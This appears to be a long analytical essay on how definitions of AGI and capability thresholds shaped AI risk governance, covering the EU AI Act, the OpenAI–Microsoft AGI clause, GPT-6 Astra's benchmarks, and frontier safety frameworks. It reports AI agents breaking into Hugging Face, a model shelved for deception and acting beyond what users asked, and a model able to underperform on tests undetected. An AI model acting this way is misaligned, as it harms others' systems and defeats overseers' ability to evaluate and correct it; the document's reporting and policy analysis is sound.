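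The Commission's original proposal covered high-risk systems but not general-purpose models, yet the rules for high-risk systems are now taking effect later. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for major categories of these systems, after the EU agreed in May 2026 to change parts of the timetable.

The case still fits the delay claim better than most. Slovenia moved a boundary in an official text, and companies played down risks that critics had stated on the grounds that the models had no specific purpose. But nobody in this dispute had to deny that the models were intelligent, because the boundary separated finished products from components that other people might turn into products.

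The evidence of harm is also firmer than in the earlier cases, because AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In 2021 and 2022, however, the critics Schyns describes had warned the EU mostly about discrimination, surveillance and false information.

France drafted duties for general-purpose systems six months before ChatGPT appeared, which makes it easier than usual to judge whether the EU would have acted sooner without the boundary. Officials who rejected the boundary were ready to regulate on the evidence available at the time. Commercial interest explains the later resistance much better than the original gap, since the Commission had no models to sell and had borrowed its approach from product safety. Companies kept lobbying after Parliament had replaced the definition, and Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that industry accounted for 86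 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023.

An earlier law might not have prevented the break-ins. The duties for general-purpose models had already applied for most of a year when the agents escaped, and the Commission's power to impose fines was due to begin weeks later. If the lawyers are right about the research exemption, the Commission could not have fined either company even if it had gained that power in 2024.

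## The OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause and the claims that AGI has arrived

The AI Act's definition determined which companies had legal duties. For nearly seven years, the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also included a definition of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology stopped at AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was declared early, and Microsoft if it was declared late.

The clause seems to have ended in April 2026. Just over four months later, OpenAI's president said that the AGI era had begun.

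### A licence that stopped at AGI

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's charter to April 2018. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI also made a safety promise that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. The promise depends on a clear definition of AGI, because nobody can estimate the chance of an event without knowing what would count as that event.

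Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Microsoft (2019) presented the partnership as a way to power OpenAI's work towards AGI, while OpenAI (2019) said it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". In OpenAI's announcement, co-founder Greg Brockman also described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to world-expert level, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". This is a much higher bar than the charter's, because a machine could do most accounting and programming better than people do without being able to compose like Bach.

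OpenAI later made the exclusion explicit. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the company's statement that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that such a system falls outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. The reason was not only financial, because the board belonged to a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity. The exclusion left the board free to decide what to do with a machine that could replace most workers, with no obligation to license it to Microsoft.

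The clause also let OpenAI decide when Microsoft's rights ended. According to Fortune (2025), people saw this as possible leverage for OpenAI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

### The reported $100 billion test

The companies seem to have dealt with that worry in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, quoted by Willison, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to a test based on commercially valuable work. Neither company gives the figure in its public announcements, so it rests on The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave investors.

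A profit test measures something different from the ability to do "most economically valuable work", because a company can increase its profits by raising prices or selling advertisements without making its model more intelligent. It is also less concrete than it sounds, because the reported wording concerned the ability to generate profits, and somebody would still have had to judge what a system could earn.

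The test suited Microsoft, which had the most to lose if OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so it could hardly have declared AGI soon. The test made AGI harder to declare, and nobody had to claim that the existing models weren't really intelligent.

### From an expert panel to fixed dates

On 28 October 2025 the companies published new terms as OpenAI restructured its business, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27 percent. The terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use.

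A lot of money still depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly about 20 percent, until the panel verified AGI, although the new terms spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products now lasted through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

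OpenAI could therefore still gain from declaring AGI early, but the declaration couldn't take effect without the panel's agreement. The panel would have had to decide a commercial question worth billions of dollars by judging whether AGI had been achieved, for which the field has no agreed test. The heads of both companies had already played down the term, as The Decoder noted. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called it "not a super useful term" two months before signing the deal that depended on it.

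On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement to reassure people that their own relationship had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" but did not give the definition.

Two months later they replaced the triggers with dates. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence, now non-exclusive, through 2032. OpenAI keeps paying a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. This seems right, since the announcement never mentions AGI and nothing in the published terms depends on declaring it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that a new set of principles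 from Altman that month also put less weight on a future AGI than OpenAI's 2018 charter had.

OpenAI never declared AGI when a declaration could have freed it from obligations to Microsoft, but this is weak evidence of what its models could do. A declaration would have started a dispute with its main supplier of computing power, and OpenAI would probably have lost under the reported profit test. Once the clause was gone, its executives could talk about AGI without starting a contract dispute. Microsoft, as a large shareholder, would benefit if such talk made OpenAI look more valuable.

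### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman, now OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. If people later asked when AGI had arrived, he told reporters, "I think it might be about this model."

He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a forecast about other people's definitions, and it's hard to see what could refute it. According to Information Age, Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while also saying that it was "sort of" here.

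Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre, who had called its Texas site "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and had sold it the chips used to train Astra.

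Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, Fortune (2026) reported. He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, whose test was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to be worth $1 billion. On an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, Huang called the milestone senseless, according to TechSpot.

Gary Marcus replied to the September post within hours, correctly saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Investors don't seem to have been impressed either, judging by the headline of *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), which includes a promise to explain why the market doesn't care.

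### Two scores for the same model

The best evidence for the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) introduced in March. It consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. They come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model each state of the game and sends back its moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so the model can keep using them.

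Comparing the two harnesses is a bit like testing one person who can remember the whole game and another who forgets everything between moves and has only a notebook. The headline scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons, but that explains almost none of the gap, since at the maximum setting Astra scores 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the adapter. At the low setting, its score with the standard harness drops to 17.5 percent. With the adapter, it scores at least 96.7 percent on every setting, even with reasoning switched off. Lost memory evidently accounts for most of Astra's poorer performance with the standard harness.

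The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role, because Astra chose the moves in both cases. OpenAI had also objected to the standard harness before Astra's launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described the effect on an earlier model.

The higher score is the better comparison with a person, because people keep their memories while they play. The lower one is better for comparing companies' models, since they all play under the same conditions, and ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. Astra was very good at these games by either score. At the maximum setting with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

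ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but it still declined to call Astra AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI.

### Two ways of scoring generality

*A Definition of AGI* and DeepMind's Levels of AGI both treat AGI as a matter of degree.

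In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not on physical work. In 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the "Emerging" level, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. By their definition, these systems were already a kind of AGI. But they thought the next level, "Competent", came closest to what many people had meant by the term, and that no public system had reached it.

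In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored models on ten equally weighted areas of ability, drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from decades of human test results. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics, up from GPT-4's 4, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

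The total depends on the choice to weight every ability equally. GPT-5 would score 52 percent (57 points out of 110) if long-term memory storage counted double, and 61 percent (67 out of 110) if mathematics counted double instead. The total can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent and still have a form of amnesia. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the total, particularly for judging what a machine might do.

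They also regard very long prompts as a workaround for a model's missing long-term memory. Brockman takes the opposite view in the Stratechery interview. To him, it is a detail whether a system remembers things by changing its parameters or by writing on a scratchpad. ARC Prize's two harnesses raise the same issue, since a model's score depends on how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the system being tested.

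The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch, compares Astra with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to robots and self-driving cars. The society concludes that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several of those proposed. It also warns against crediting Astra with the abilities of other systems. Around the time of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

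Astra's verdict changes with the definition, even though the machine stays the same:

| Definition | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) | Handles many topics and tasks, however imperfectly | Passes, as earlier language models did |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Fails if physical work counts, and is unproven for office work |
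| ARC Prize | Acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently | Passes on these games, but unproven beyond them |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Plausible, but depends on which tasks the testers choose |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks in ten areas of cognition | Fails if it can't store long-term memories without external notes |
| Steve Wozniak's coffee test | Goes into an unfamiliar kitchen and makes coffee | Fails without a robot body |

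The results that the AGI Society collected support calling Astra "unproven for office work." OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6 percent on a test of using a computer and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of agents. These scores are weak evidence that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, though they don't show that people do better on the same tasks.

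### Why the argument doesn't end

One explanation is that nobody could ever settle the dispute. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, which people go on disputing because each use of the word involves judging what is valuable. AGI looks like one of these concepts. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's charter puts economic productivity above care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning. Benchmark results can't refute her objection, because it isn't about what Astra can do.

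Values can't be the whole explanation, though, because people used the term "AGI" for years with much less trouble. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the term to the destination of a road trip. A driver several hundred miles away needs only the name of the city, but in the suburbs needs a street address. Similarly, "AGI" was precise enough to distinguish a chess program from a human mind, but it is too vague to classify machines that do some of a person's work brilliantly and some of it badly. Consistent with this, Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had expected a moment everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

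Irving's comparison also helps explain why moving the goalposts can be reasonable. Deep Blue had already shown that a machine can pass a test without having the wider ability the test stood for, and keeping such a test out of a sense of fair play would be silly. ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice and plans to do so again. It also admits that it was wrong to expect, before launch, that people would keep needing fewer actions than machines. When Astra proved otherwise, ARC Prize reported the result as a major milestone instead of faulting the measure.

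Critics can abuse this freedom. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but in September he pointed instead to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. These include making Nobel-calibre discoveries and writing Pulitzer-calibre books, which hardly any adult can do. Forrester is right that the list is too hard for a test of ordinary human ability. But Marcus and Brundage published it long before Astra existed, so Marcus can't have invented it to deny that Astra is AGI. He chose between two existing standards, much as John Tyndall chose between two true descriptions of science.

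The third explanation is hype. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that years of overpromising, backed by venture capital, make an ill-defined technology seem urgent and democratic oversight seem out of date. In their paper on AGI as a "north-star goal", Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that the term creates an illusion of agreement and lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. When OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

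This explains Huang's post quite well, but it explains less well why OpenAI, which had an even greater interest in the AGI title, left the term out of its official launch posts, or why investors barely reacted. The complaint about neglected harms has some support in Axios' launch story, which mentions a tennis-court booking but not surveillance, bias or the people who label training data. Yet much of that story is about other present dangers, including the July break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's admission that Astra was harder to monitor when tests checked whether it could evade oversight.

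### Did the lower bar raise the alarm?

If people had discounted the risks of AGI because it was far away, hearing that it had arrived should have frightened them. Brockman did connect AGI's arrival with its risks. In the Stratechery interview, he called the need to pace development and attend to safety "the core of this moment", and said safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development.

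Huang congratulated OpenAI and promised more chips, but drew no such conclusion. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to The Next Web, Pachocki called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. He had already signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development, so his alarm predated Brockman's announcement.

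A weaker definition of AGI could also make people less concerned about AI risk. People once imagined AGI as something that would transform or destroy civilisation. If the word now refers to a product that formats contracts and fills in tax forms, someone may conclude that AGI came, life went on and the warnings were exaggerated. That would be a mistake, because the warnings were about much more capable machines. Walsh, Johnson and Marcus made a different argument in September, that the evidence for AGI was missing. One can accept that and still worry about Astra.

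The reported profit test clearly raised the boundary for AGI, and Brockman and Huang lowered it. But these episodes don't meet the second condition for delay, that someone used the boundary to discount a stated risk. The contract used AGI to divide money and control. Altman came closest to discounting a risk when he said that declaring AGI had no significance, but he was talking about the declaration, and he went on to say that his staff preferred to discuss superintelligence and its challenges.

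OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks before anyone at the company welcomed reporters to the AGI era. This harm partly satisfies the third condition, and it occurred whether or not the agents' model met any of the definitions in the table.

An earlier declaration would probably not have prevented it. The terms published in October 2025 tied payments and licences to AGI, but did not tie any safety test to it. The one loss may be the nonprofit board's power to withhold AGI from Microsoft, which OpenAI had presented as part of how it would keep to its mission. If the reported profit test was real, the board couldn't have used that power on a dangerous model until the model could also earn about $100 billion. OpenAI did slow Astra's release to add safety testing, but its reason was that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer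 systems.

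## Dangerous-capability thresholds as a replacement for the question of intelligence

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the harm the model could do to other people's computers. The company was applying a capability threshold, which is a stated level of a specific dangerous ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards. It didn't have to decide first whether Astra was AGI. If such thresholds work, disagreement about what counts as real intelligence doesn't make anyone less safe.

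The case for dangerous-capability thresholds relies on a point Norbert Wiener made in 1960, that a machine can be dangerous without superior intelligence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues apply this point to AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report from April 2026. (Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked and revised it.) They review eight definitions of AGI and closely related ideas, and argue that dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biological research and persuasion may come before AGI under any definition. The argument is easy to accept, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen might still be very bad at running a business. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a model could meet an economic definition of AGI without pursuing goals of its own, the behavior that worries many safety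 researchers. Waiting for AGI is therefore a bad way to decide when to take precautions.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 companies have now followed Anthropic's example.

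The developer starts with a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe and names the ability the model would need to do so. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

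Next, the developer tests whether the model has the ability. Testers have to try hard to get the model's best performance, because a carelessly tested model looks safer than it is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists this effort among the practices that company policies share. Google DeepMind also looks for warning signs below its thresholds, to leave time to prepare.

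The result determines which safeguards the model needs. To reduce weapons risks, Anthropic uses classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards outsiders who find ways around them, and protects the model from theft. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

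None of these steps requires a definition of intelligence. They are more direct than the EU's compute threshold, because they concern what a model can do. But somebody still has to judge how much help is "significant".

### Precautions before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then allowed release with ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it added the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

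Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs, as High capability in biology, although it had no definite proof that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

In both cases the company acted because it could not show that the model was safe enough. Unlike the White House council of 2016, which had only asked for benchmarks, Anthropic and OpenAI had decided beforehand what to do when a model reached one. These cases don't show that the safeguards stopped an attack, or that the companies would have kept their promises if the safeguards had been much more expensive.

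A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post critical of the 2025 framework, called this threshold "extremely high". Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model Astra had reached it.

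OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. Astra also combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

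### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. A capability threshold doesn't seem to have decided this. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back with them.

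These facts are about how the model tends to behave, whereas a capability threshold is about what it could do. OpenAI had just released a model with Critical cyber abilities, so another Critical rating could not have explained why only one of the models was fit for release.

The threshold may still have contributed indirectly. When OpenAI rated the first Astra Critical, it wrote that a model with such abilities could do harm even without a malicious user, so it needed "a very high standard for alignment". A little deception is more worrying in a model that can break into well-protected computers. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured evidence about risk before a developer continues any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.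 The developer would have to argue that the model is safe, rather than only check whether it has a listed ability.

### Persuasion leaves the list

Persuasion was one of four abilities OpenAI tracked in 2023. A model would count as High if it could write more persuasively than people typically do, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024 OpenAI placed GPT-4o just inside the Medium level.

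In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle the risk through its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring for misuse after release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to The Decoder, OpenAI would now track a capability only if its risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. By "severe", OpenAI meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

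Persuasion fits those criteria badly. A misleading political campaign rarely kills thousands of people, and voters can later change their minds. But this follows from how OpenAI defined severe harm. Someone who considered swinging a national election a severe harm would have kept the category.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That level of persuasion would very probably count as High under OpenAI's 2023 definition.

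*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla in November 2026, reports a more reassuring experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

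The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Covert influence is harder to notice, so its weakness in this experiment is reassuring, though even one point could matter in a close vote. Open persuasion was much stronger, and a fraudster asking for money doesn't need to be subtle. The experiment therefore makes covert influence look less worrying, but it doesn't show that persuasion was too weak to track.

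Other frameworks moved in the opposite direction. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company complies with new laws and also covers "harmful manipulation". Because of regulation, a risk close to the one OpenAI had dropped thus returned to its published policies after 13 months. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the Preparedness Framework may still use different definitions of catastrophic risk.

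### Other thresholds that moved

Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason to move to ASL-3. In October 2024 the company demoted this threshold to a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had included the ability partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed the level it had chosen didn't justify ASL-3. In 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its main categories to a group of risks it considered less well understood.

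On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also stopped requiring the security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards, and that a few employees capable of stealing a model added little to it. The argument is plausible, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

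The hardest threshold to define has been the one for AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into two levels. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research. The following February, Anthropic (2026) reported that ruling out that ability in its newest model required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it completely rewrote the policy and left out the entry-level threshold.

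The remaining threshold is much higher. By July 2026, it was met only if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed for reasons plausibly due to automation. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods normally improve AI by a combined factor of 9 a year. Progress would have doubled in speed if AI improved by a factor of about 81 in one year, which would normally take two years.

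Anthropic's July clarification measures the doubling against the earlier pace of progress rather than the pace without AI's help. Suppose that progress has been running at a factor of 9 a year and would have slowed to 3, but AI's help keeps it at 9. Two years at 3 also give 9, so AI has doubled the speed compared with what it would otherwise have been. This does not meet the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. That's reasonable for detecting an explosion, but it means AI could be responsible for half of all progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

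Developers have also kept some safeguards and tightened others. When Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold, it kept a separate category for AI systems that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. It expects a developer to argue that such sabotage won't happen, even if the systems can't yet replace its researchers. OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its framework again to cover training more fully.

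The companies have also loosened the restrictions that apply when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI originally promised not to release a model whose risk was above Medium after safeguards. Since 2025 it has allowed the release of models rated High if they have adequate safeguards, and has said it might release one rated Critical if a rival already had. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, separating what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

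GovAI replied that, on balance, it was better to be honest about these constraints than to keep commitments a company wouldn't follow. This is fair, but it shows the limit of the approach. Even with a precise threshold for identifying dangerous models, nothing forces a company to stop when its model crosses it.

### Why better models are harder to measure

METR reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that AI time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that METR put it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that December. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public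 models now reach up to 27 hours.

The speed alone makes thresholds hard to use. Anthropic publishes its regular reports on risk every three to six months. At METR's rate, a time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six, so a model that handles 8-hour tasks in one report could have a successor that handles 25-hour tasks in the next. (Anthropic also publishes extra reports when a new model is significantly more capable.)

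Long tasks are also expensive to test, because testers have to find skilled people and pay them for days of work to measure how long each task takes. The comparison with people also becomes less informative as models catch up. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. Failing a test can show that a model is below a threshold, but once the model passes almost everything, the test can't show how far above the threshold it is.

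OpenAI's model Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The flaws were already public, so Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

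A capable model may even do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without being caught when testers instructed it to. OpenAI didn't find that Astra did this on its own, but this ability makes a low score weaker evidence of inability than it used to be. This is a much bigger problem for a safety threshold than for an argument about AGI, where the only consequence of deliberately failing a test is that the model isn't called AGI.

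### Did the thresholds cause delay?

Persuasion clearly meets the first of the four conditions for delay, because OpenAI changed which risks it tracked. It partly meets the second, since OpenAI used its new criteria to give the risk less attention but kept other rules against misuse. It is doubtful that persuasion meets the condition about outcomes, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured the ability to persuade, not harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe. Google DeepMind's decision suggests that a company without OpenAI's criteria would have kept tracking persuasion, so the change may have led to the loss of up to 13 months of formal attention at one company.

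AI agents later escaped from tests at both companies, but this doesn't show that the demotion of autonomous replication was more serious, because breaking into another organisation isn't the same as surviving and copying oneself. Anthropic's old threshold would also have led to ASL-3, which the company adopted in 2025 anyway and which mainly protects against misuse and theft.

OpenAI's distinction between High and Critical provides the most direct evidence that a different threshold would have prevented harm. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had rated no model Critical, so its framework required full safeguards only before release. The agents did their damage during a test. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for its public products would have prevented the incident.

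It still falls short on the second condition. OpenAI monitored some internal training closely and did not dismiss critics' concerns on the grounds that its models were rated only High. But it wrongly assumed, as the EU AI Act's drafters had, that most of the danger begins when a product reaches the public. In April 2026, three months before the break-in, Sarma and colleagues had advised that safety measures should depend on what a model can do, since a dangerous ability can matter before widespread release.

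## Experiments and surveys on definitions and judged risk

Nobody can rerun the history of AI with a different definition of intelligence, so the historical cases can only suggest the links in the delay claim. Several recent studies each test one of these links, using experiments that give two groups of people different descriptions of a machine and compare their answers, or surveys that ask experts the same question in different words.

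Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University tested whether news about AI changes what people think is essential to being human. The idea dates from the time of AlphaGo's victories, when they noticed that people kept turning the conversation to what the program couldn't do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Their five studies, published in 2023, had 5,111 participants in all.

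They began with a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities they thought AI shared, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. They thought the other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, were distinctive to humans. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

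In the main test, half of about 800 participants read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Later studies checked whether people were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and found that merely mentioning progress in AI was enough to produce the effect.

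Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect, but it isn't quite the one Pamela McCorduck described. They had expected participants to downgrade the abilities that machines now share, such as logic and language. Instead, participants gave more importance to love and humour and the same importance to everything else, much as commentators in 1997 reacted to Deep Blue by adding requirements for intelligence.

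The defensive reaction isn't automatic either. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which watching an emotional, dancing robot made participants see other people as less human, meaning more mechanical or more like animals. The effect reversed when the researchers said the robot had superhuman abilities such as infrared and X-ray vision. So people may distinguish humans from machines more sharply when a machine is obviously unlike them, whereas the usual account is that they do so when a machine seems too similar.

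Santoro and Monin measured people's ideas about humanity, not intelligence, and did not ask how dangerous people thought AI was. Someone who reads about AI could decide that love is what makes us human and still become more frightened of AI. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin said they had collected their data in the months before ChatGPT, and wondered whether people who now use such programs every day would still feel threatened.

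### What makes an AI seem threatening

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) asked about danger in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. All participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

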